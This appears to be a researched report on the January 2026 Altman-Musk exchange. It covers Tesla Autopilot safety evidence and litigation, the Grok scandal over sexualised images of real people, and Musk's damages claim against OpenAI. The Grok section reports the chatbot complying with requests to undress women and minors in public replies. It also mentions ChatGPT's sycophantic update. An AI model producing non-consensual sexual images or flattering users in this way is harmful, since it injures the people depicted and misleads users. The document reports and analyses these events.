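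Simpler driver aids have better safety evidence than partial automation. Nissans with collision warnings and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and adding partial automation did not reduce claims further, according to CleanTechnica (2024). David Harkey, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). This weakens Musk's argument, because a Tesla can brake automatically in an emergency without also steering itself continuously.

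These studies found no clear benefit from partial automation, but they didn't find that it causes extra crashes. None of them included Teslas. Autopilot could prevent more crashes than the BMW and Nissan systems because it can do more, or it could cause more because drivers trust it more.

### Whether Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention

Autopilot can steer for long stretches without trouble, but it can also fail to react to a stopped truck or a person in the road. The driver must then take over within seconds. The better the system works the rest of the time, the less reason a driver has to keep watching. Whether Autopilot was safe to release therefore depends heavily on what Tesla did to keep drivers attentive.

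NHTSA compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with software that would operate in a wide range of conditions. The agency said this created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

When a driver using Autopilot tried to adjust the steering by hand, the wheel resisted, and pushing harder switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. A Tesla driver who wanted to stay involved had to keep turning Autosteer back on, so it was easier to sit back and let the car drive.

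Drivers in the crashes NHTSA studied had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, yet in 78% of the cases with enough data, they steered less than a second before impact or not at all. Tesla's checks may therefore not have measured whether drivers were watching the road. In March 2023, a Tesla at highway speed in North Carolina hit a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded from public information that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child.

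Tesla says the driver is responsible. It has always maintained that Autopilot was, in the words of the law firm Hanson Bridgett, "never intended as a substitute for human judgment". This is a fair point about a driver who ignores the warnings, but a weaker defence of the design, because a company that sells millions of cars knows that some drivers will look away. When Tesla filed its recall, it acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

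### The name

NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which it said suggests that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". An aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot's supervision, which Tesla's defenders could cite in support of the name, but pilots, unlike car buyers, train for years to provide it.

California took Tesla to a hearing over the name "Autopilot". After five days of evidence, an administrative law judge (an official who decides disputes involving state agencies) ruled in December 2025 that using the name for these features was misleading and broke state law. The judge wrote that the name "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek (2026).

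The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. According to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the department permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the Autopilot name before it would suspend the dealer licence.

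When Altman attacked Autopilot on 20 January 2026, Tesla was still within those 60 days. He described a single ride, though he could have cited an official ruling from the previous month. On 17 February, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had earlier changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise.

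Electrek called Tesla's new emphasis on Full Self-Driving that winter a "convenient FSD pivot". Tesla also moved the system to subscriptions that winter. Dropping the Autopilot name and promoting a different product may reduce confusion among new buyers, but it does not by itself make existing owners more attentive.

Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, had also called the name misleading in May 2025, in a suit over a fatal crash. He dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed information but let the fraud claim continue, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla buyers are pursuing a separate class action over the company's promises about self-driving. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla wants an appeals court to break up the class because some buyers may not have seen the disputed statement.

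These cases concern what the name led people to believe, but they don't establish how many drivers looked away because of it. After a year of daily use, a driver has probably learned more from how the car behaves than from what Tesla calls the system, so the name may matter most in the first weeks of ownership.

### The recall of December 2023

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. It covered 2,031,220 cars, every Tesla in the United States with any version of Autopilot. The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

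- an optional setting in which turning the wheel by accident switches off the cruise control as well as Autosteer, so that the car slows and the driver notices
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot comes on
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore its warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y

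In April 2024, on the day it closed its main investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the recall update installed, including nine in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. These crashes don't prove that the update failed, since it might have prevented many others, and NHTSA did not yet know how many miles the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on.

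The agency's own tests are more worrying. When the driver-facing camera was covered, its engineers could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. They also found that a driver could change the optional cruise-control setting while the car was moving. That setting was off by default in updated cars, so it would help only drivers who knew about the problem and looked for the solution.

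Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis had gone into showing that the changes would improve safety. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes. The second investigation does not appear to have produced a public conclusion by early December 2026.

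The recall is better evidence for Altman's judgement about the original release than anything in his post. Tesla had sold cars with Autopilot for years before it added these checks, most of which it could deliver as software. Suspending drivers who ignore warnings did not require a later breakthrough in AI, so Tesla could probably have started doing it much earlier.

### Open investigations into Full Self-Driving

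NHTSA has since turned much of its attention to Full Self-Driving. Its most advanced investigation of the system concerns sun glare, fog and airborne dust, which can impair the car's cameras. The agency suspects that the system sometimes fails to detect this and so doesn't warn the driver. It opened the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and, according to Electrek, is the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

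Before the upgrade, the investigation covered about 2.4 million cars and nine crashes, in which NHTSA counted one death. NHTSA is investigating whether a particular defect exists, not whether Teslas crash more than other cars, so the very low number of crashes for so many cars doesn't settle the question. If the software can't detect when its cameras are failing, attentive drivers may still react too late because they assume the car has detected what they see.

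In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency said the document seemed particularly relevant to the limits of the camera-only system Tesla adopted in 2021. The document could show that Tesla's engineers knew about those limits, although the title alone doesn't establish that.

Another investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic offences such as driving through red lights and changing into oncoming lanes. It initially covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

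NHTSA is also auditing how Tesla reports crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) says that many of the company's reports arrived several months or more after the crash. These delays could make a new version of the software look safer than it is until the missing reports arrive.

Not every investigation has gone against Tesla. In July 2026 the agency closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 cars, having found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The investigations into Full Self-Driving don't bear directly on Altman's remark, which was about Autopilot.

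### The Benavides case

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph, killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued. McGee settled with them, so Tesla was the only defendant at the trial in Miami in 2025. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

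In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Carscoops reported that this was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash. The jurors evidently accepted much of Tesla's argument about the driver. But according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, they also concluded that Tesla's design and release of Autopilot had helped make his inattention possible.

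The jury awarded $329 million in damages, some to compensate for the harm and some to punish Tesla. Tesla has to pay a third of the compensation, matching its share of the blame, and all of the punitive damages.

| Award | Jury's total | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
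| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. The $329 million that some news reports said Tesla owed includes $86 million that the jury assigned to McGee.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to cancel the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law" and that hearing about Musk's public statements had misled the jury. It also asked her to cut the compensation to at most $69 million, of which it would pay $23 million, and to cap any punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to Newsio (2025).

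The cap matters only if a court applies it to Tesla's share of the compensation. Three times the full $129 million in compensation is $387 million, which is more than the jury awarded. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million share is about $128 million, which would reduce the total Tesla owes, including that share, to about $170 million. If Tesla also won its argument about compensation, it would owe about $92 million.

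Bloom refused all of Tesla's requests in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

Several groups have asked the Eleventh Circuit to side with Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, especially since the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features not standard in the industry. NHTSA's comparison suggests that Tesla was behind other carmakers in at least one area, driver monitoring, although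 NHTSA made it after the 2019 crash.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also wants the court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, and Alabama and Georgia support him, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. He filed his brief on 9 July, about a month after suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. He has been far more forgiving of Tesla, though the two cases rest partly on different laws, so his positions don't necessarily conflict.

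The verdict strongly supports Altman. Tesla has challenged it without success so far, and it concerns the product's design as well as one man's driving. But the jury judged a single crash involving a 2019 car and did not have to decide whether Autopilot prevents more deaths than it causes.

### Settlements and other cases

Tesla has settled several other cases before a jury decided them. On 18 February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, was driving a Model S on a Californian motorway at about four in the morning with Autopilot on. The car was travelling at around 70 mph when it hit a fire engine parked across the lane at the scene of an earlier crash. Mendoza Martinez died, and his brother Caleb, in the passenger seat, was badly hurt.

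Their family argued that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements had misled drivers. Chhabria's May 2025 ruling in this case would have let the family use Musk's promises as evidence at trial. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026. IT之家 attributes the settlement to that ruling, but the settlement came more than a year later, and the Benavides verdict may have worried Tesla just as much.

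A few months earlier, Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in which a car using Full Self-Driving killed a pedestrian. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), that crash had led to a federal defect investigation. IT之家 cites reports that plaintiffs' demands against Tesla over the two systems total as much as $14.5 billion, though courts often award much less.

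A settlement is weak evidence of fault, because a company may pay to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the risk of another very large award. Settling also keeps documents and testimony private, and these might have helped Tesla as easily as hurt it. Tesla has won some of these cases, and Carscoops says that before Benavides the company typically won or settled before a verdict. This suggests that juries have often accepted the argument that the driver was to blame.

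## What were the Grok decisions that Altman alluded to?

Altman did not say which decisions he meant. He was most likely alluding to the scandal at the time over Grok's sexualised pictures of real people, as Asianet Newsable and other outlets assumed. But there were other controversies over Grok, such as the racist messages that Axios later mentioned alongside the images.

If Altman meant the images, "decisions" was a fair word, because xAI and X had chosen to release the features that produced them. Users got the pictures by asking Grok in plain language, without having to break into it or trick it. None of the official cases that followed concerns a death, so the scandal is better evidence of how Musk's companies handle safety than of whether ChatGPT is dangerous.

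### How the editing worked

Grok has its own account on X, which replies publicly when users mention it in a post to ask a question or request a picture. In late December 2025, many users began replying to other people's photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini". Grok altered the photographs and posted the results in the same threads, where the women pictured and their followers could see them.

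Reporters had found cases of this as early as May 2025. The requests multiplied after 29 December, when X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. The editing feature was already available for the last two days of the earlier period, which suggests that Musk's posts helped spread the trend, though it might have taken off over the New Year holiday without him.

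*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image. About 95% of the mentions were replies, nearly all by someone who had not written the original post. These figures include ordinary questions, so they don't measure abuse, but they show that people mostly used Grok under other people's posts.

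Some of the people in the photographs were minors. Bouchaud describes teenagers, most of them girls, who had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as making them appear as a ballerina. Other users then asked Grok to sexualise the same pictures. Grok complied in every example the study quotes, though these all come from a single thread.

### The choices behind it

xAI chose what Grok would generate. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website that let users make adult content, including full nudity, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). This setting was separate from the Grok account on X, where most of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear. But it shows that xAI had decided to allow sexual images months before the scandal.

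Allowing adult content does not in itself harm anyone, and OpenAI was preparing to allow some in ChatGPT when Altman wrote his post. It becomes dangerous when the same software also accepts photographs of real people. Such software must reliably refuse sexual requests about people who haven't consented, and Grok either had no safeguard against those requests or had one that was easy to bypass with simple wording.

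X chose to let users edit other people's photographs in public. Someone determined to sexualise a stranger's picture could already save it and upload it to another service, but X removed those steps. Grok's replies were also public by default, whereas most chatbots leave the user to decide whether to share a picture.

Musk's companies also seem to have spent little on preventing misuse. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents first reported by The Washington Post and cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Other employees may also have worked on safety, but a team of three could not have tested an image editor for a service of that size very thoroughly.

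There is less evidence about Musk's own role. Indicator cites a CNN report that the wave of images followed a meeting in which he expressed frustration about restrictions on Grok's image and video tools. If the report is accurate, he wanted fewer restrictions shortly before the lack of them became a scandal. It doesn't show that he ordered anyone to remove a particular safeguard.

### How many images Grok made

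The best-known estimate, about three million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced from 29 December to 8 January. It judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives about three million. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

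The sampling error is small. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share found and n is the size of the sample. Here it comes to about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images either way. The Center's figure for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images in the sample. Scaled up, these give about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

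The Center's definition of a sexualised image matters much more than its sampling. It included images of someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual, so an ordinary beach picture could count. The Center also used software to help sort the images. A spokesperson told SW Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed", but people can disagree about what is sexual and often misjudge age.

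The Center also did not say how many of the images were made without the permission of the person shown, as The Journal pointed out. Indicator noted that adult-content creators seemed to account for a sizeable part of what was visible on X, and many of them were presumably happy with the results. Three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number of non-consensual ones is lower. Nobody has published a good estimate of that number.

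Conger and colleagues reached a lower total by a different method. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images from the nine days they studied, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center's figure for women was almost two million, so most of the gap between the two estimates disappears when both count only women. This agreement is the best reason to trust the general scale of the estimates.

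Smaller counts are broadly consistent with these. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with an average of about 270,000 in the Center's estimate. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that Peryton Intelligence counted requests rather than images, with a peak of 199,612 on 2 January.

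The figures for children differ more. Bouchaud also examined 20,000 images, mostly from before the peak, and used a Google model to estimate age. About 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but many of those pictures were not sexual. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing, less than a third of the Center's 101, though the two studies used different dates and criteria. Even at Bouchaud's lower rate, 4.6 million images would include nearly 7,000 such images.

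### What X and xAI changed

The companies first threatened users. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". A day earlier he had posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. By then women were publicly asking Grok to delete pictures of themselves, and his post suggested that he did not take the trend very seriously.

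On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account. The number of images fell sharply, and the share made by paying users rose from 22% to virtually all. AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". That is a reasonable description, although subscribers who have given X payment details may also be easier to identify. People who didn't pay could still use a separate editing button on X and Grok's own app and website.

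X went further on 14 January, saying it would no longer let anyone, including subscribers, use Grok's account to create "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The same day, Musk wrote that he was aware of no "naked underage images" from Grok, "Literally zero." His statement neither contradicts nor addresses the estimates, which mostly concern bikinis, underwear and transparent clothes. AI Forensics separately examined about 2,000 conversations from Grok's own service, where the images were far more explicit, and reported some to French regulators because the people in them appeared to be minors.

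The restrictions on X had an effect. According to AI Forensics, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Much of the fall was probably due to the limit to paying users or to changes X had not announced, since it happened no later than the day of the second announcement.

After the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule did not cover the Grok app or website, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted at the time that the app reportedly still "digitally undresses" people. X was also slow to remove images Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on the site.

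AI Forensics found that Grok could still make sexualised images of people on 20 January, the day Altman wrote his post. By then, X had fixed most of the public part of the problem but had left the private part largely alone. Leaving the private part alone was also a decision, because xAI controlled both services and could have applied the same rule to each.

The later evidence is less complete. By 19 March xAI had limited image generation on Grok's app and website to paying subscribers. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still available on Grok's platform. In October, Britain's media regulator disclosed further restrictions on the chatbot. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which covered that announcement, also cites Reuters'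 findings that Grok would sexualise people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article gives no date for those tests, so they may predate the new restrictions.

### The companies' defence

X and xAI have mainly argued that users are responsible for what they ask Grok to make. Under xAI's terms of service, users "own and are responsible for" the results. OpenAI made a similar argument when it accused Adam Raine of misusing ChatGPT, as Tesla does about inattentive drivers. The argument has some merit in Grok's case, because users who asked it to undress strangers knew what they were doing, and many behaved worse than drivers who looked away from the road.

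But more than one party can be to blame for the same picture. AI Forensics argues that X and xAI could have foreseen the misuse because no one had to get around a safeguard. It adds that the two companies had the same owner, so neither could blame an outside supplier. The law has traditionally protected social networks because they only carry what users post, but in this case the company's own software produced the image and posted it from the company's own account.

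X told users that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, which is hard to reconcile with the week in which it kept the feature running for subscribers. Its defenders could more plausibly point out that other tools already did the same thing, but experts told Conger and colleagues that Grok's public setting and scale were unique. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, and Grok posted more sexualised images than that in a single day. The comparison is rough, because videos take more work than still pictures and are often more explicit.

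When British prime minister Keir Starmer said that all options were open, including a ban on X, Musk called the government fascist and said it wanted "any excuse for censorship". A ban on the whole network would have silenced a great deal of lawful speech, but requiring X to switch off one feature would not have, as X showed when it restricted the feature itself a few days later.

### What governments have done

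The table gives the main official responses. None of these authorities appears to have fined X or xAI over the images.

| Place | First steps | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January |
| India | Ordered X in January to remove unlawful images and review Grok | No penalty appears to be public |
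| Britain | Opened an investigation on 12 January | The regulator is deciding whether X broke the law |
| European Union | Ordered X on 8 January to keep its records on Grok, then opened an investigation | Undecided |
| France | Widened a criminal investigation in January | Continuing |
| California | Opened an investigation on 14 January and told xAI to stop two days later | No penalty appears to be public |

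The countries that blocked Grok got the fastest response. Malaysia lifted its ban after 12 days, when X said it had added safety measures, and the Philippines blocked the chatbot for less than a week on similar terms. The measures may not have worked everywhere, since researchers were still producing sexualised images in the same period. India used its existing powers over online platforms. Its technology ministry demanded that X remove images and punish the users responsible, and ordered it to examine Grok's technology and governance, correct any shortcomings and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

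Britain's investigation is among the most advanced. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October Ofcom said it had begun deciding whether X had met its legal duties. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X. After X changed its systems, Ofcom narrowed the rest of the inquiry to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

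The same Ofcom (2026) update also covered how quickly X deals with reports of suspected hate and terrorist content, and some headlines that month were about this, not Grok. Britain's data-protection regulator has been separately investigating X and xAI since February, and in January the government brought forward a law that makes it a crime to create non-consensual intimate images with AI.

The European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, almost a year after the images appeared. The Digital Services Act, the law it is applying, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it. AI Forensics adds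 that X's reports recognised generative AI as a source of risk, which makes it harder for the company to say it had not considered the danger.

The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 over its blue checkmarks and other breaches of the rules, rather than over Grok (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting those breaches (Lecourrier.vn, *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department, and pressure from Washington may be making the Commission more cautious about Grok.

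An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules when it hasn't yet enforced the old ones. The ban could still fill a gap, because AI Forensics found that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own app and website, which produced the most explicit images.

French prosecutors have gone furthest against Musk personally. On 3 February they searched X's offices in Paris with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. They summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April, which Musk did not attend. Prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation, which also covers Holocaust denial and alleged abuse of X's algorithms.

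Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that the prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. The timing of one announcement fits this suspicion. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that engagement on the site had just reached its highest level ever, though he did not mention the images. But a company can profit from a scandal without having planned it, and the bikini posts are equally consistent with Musk simply finding the trend funny.

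In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law, which is the clearest official finding so far.

In the United States, the states have done more than the federal government. Thirty-five attorneys general called on xAI in January to stop letting people make sexual deepfakes. On 1 August Minnesota banned apps and websites that let users generate non-consensual sexualised images, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI asked a federal court to block the law. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September, although the Justice Department had supported xAI. The challenge seems inconsistent with X's promise of zero tolerance, though a company can oppose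 non-consensual images and still object to how a particular law defines them.

### Lawsuits by people in the images

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She had reported that users were making sexualised pictures from her photographs, including one of her as a child. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued over abusive images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them, and the city of Baltimore sued under consumer-protection law. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued in June for misuse of private information.

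The case that could affect the most people is a proposed class action that women brought in federal court in California. xAI wanted the women to reveal their names, but the judge let them remain anonymous because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September xAI also failed to have the case paused or moved to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. Both rulings were procedural and did not decide whether xAI is liable.

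Another proposed class action, filed in August, makes the more serious allegation that xAI knowingly lets Grok create non-consensual sexual images, including images of child abuse, and uses them to train it further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that were true, each abusive image could make Grok better at producing more. The claim is untested, and the plaintiffs would probably need xAI's internal training records to prove it.

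Causation should be easier to prove in these cases than in the families' suits against OpenAI. A woman whose altered photograph appeared under her own post can point to the image, the request and Grok's public reply, so the main dispute will be over who is legally responsible for the image.

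## What did the exchange have to do with Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI?

Musk posted his warning about ChatGPT four days after he asked a federal court to award him between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and its backer Microsoft. His case concerned promises OpenAI had allegedly made to him as a donor, not the deaths, and the judge later kept most of the argument about AI safety out of the trial. Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. His rivalry with OpenAI explains the warning better than the lawsuit does, though the timing is a reason for suspicion.

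### What Musk accused OpenAI of

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He says he gave it on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, meaning it would publish its technology for others to use. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. If a charity accepts money for a specific purpose, a court can hold it to that purpose. Musk argued that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had abandoned the purpose of his donations by building a for-profit business with Microsoft's money.

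He also claimed unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that fairly belongs to someone else, and accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break its promises. A court filing by OpenAI (2026) said he had started with 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time the trial began, he was focusing on the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims.

OpenAI replied that Musk's gifts had no conditions attached and that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had accepted the idea of a for-profit arm in 2017, turned against OpenAI when he couldn't control it, and sued to harass a competitor. Altman and Musk agreed that Musk would have started with control of the for-profit, but they disagreed about how long he meant to keep it. Altman testified that Musk first wanted 90% and then insisted on at least a majority, according to Taha (2026), in *Jury throws out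 Musk case against OpenAI*. Musk told jurors that his initial majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined, Bloomberg Government reported.

On 15 January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the last attempts by OpenAI and Microsoft to avoid a trial because she considered the evidence unclear but sufficient for a jury to weigh. In September 2017, a colleague told Musk that Brockman wanted to keep OpenAI's nonprofit structure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes a private note that Brockman wrote two months later: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) The note suggests that Brockman knew a reassurance to Musk might prove false, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had legally bound itself to stay a nonprofit.

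Neither of Musk's two conditions concerned user safety. Proving that ChatGPT caused all nine deaths would not have helped him prove that OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit. He linked the two subjects by arguing that commercial pressure makes companies move faster than is safe. That is plausible, and OpenAI's reliance on users' ratings before the sycophantic update of April 2025 is a possible example, but a nonprofit that wanted a popular chatbot could have made the same mistake.

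### How Musk's expert reached $79 billion to $134 billion

Musk's lawyers filed the demand on Friday 16 January, the day after the judge's ruling. Musk wrote on X that day that he "can't wait to start the trial", according to *Elon Musk Says OpenAI and Microsoft Owe Him Up to $134 Billion* (Shibu, 2026). His two posts about ChatGPT came the following Monday and Tuesday.

The demand combined two estimates by C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist Musk had hired as an expert witness. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, gives the exact figures.

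| Alleged wrongful gains | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
| Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Total | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |

For OpenAI, Wazzan multiplied three numbers:

wrongful gain = V × s × m

V is the current value of the for-profit company, s is the nonprofit's share of it, and m is the share of the nonprofit's value that Wazzan credited to Musk (50% to 75%). Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and the nonprofit owned about 26% of it. With m at 50%, the formula gives $65 billion, almost exactly the low estimate. With m at 75%, it gives $97.5 billion, so Wazzan presumably also used a higher value for the nonprofit's stake in the high estimate.

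The 50% to 75% figure matters most and is the hardest to justify. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the four things Wazzan based it on: Musk's share of OpenAI's funding before he left in 2018, the stake proposed for him in 2017, his stake in xAI, and his non-monetary contributions. In his filing, Musk put his share of the early funding at 60%. But he never received the proposed stake, and xAI is a different company, so those two stakes measure what he could negotiate rather than what he added to OpenAI. He had also left almost five years before ChatGPT came out.

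RTÉ's *Musk seeks up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft* reports that Musk compared himself to an early investor, who can earn many times the original stake. He sought roughly 2,000 to 3,500 times what he gave. Unlike an investor, who gets shares in return for the risk, a donor normally gets nothing back. OpenAI and Microsoft called the analysis behind his claim "made up" and "unverifiable" and asked the judge to exclude it. She refused, because she had to decide whether the method was reliable enough for jurors to hear, not whether she agreed with it.

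### Who was to receive the money

When Musk posted his warning, he was accusing OpenAI's leaders of taking a charity's assets, but he was also seeking much of that charity's wealth for himself. In his January filing, he claimed he was "now entitled to disgorge" the gains. Wazzan confirmed in his deposition that, if Musk won, some of the OpenAI nonprofit's wealth "would transfer to Musk".

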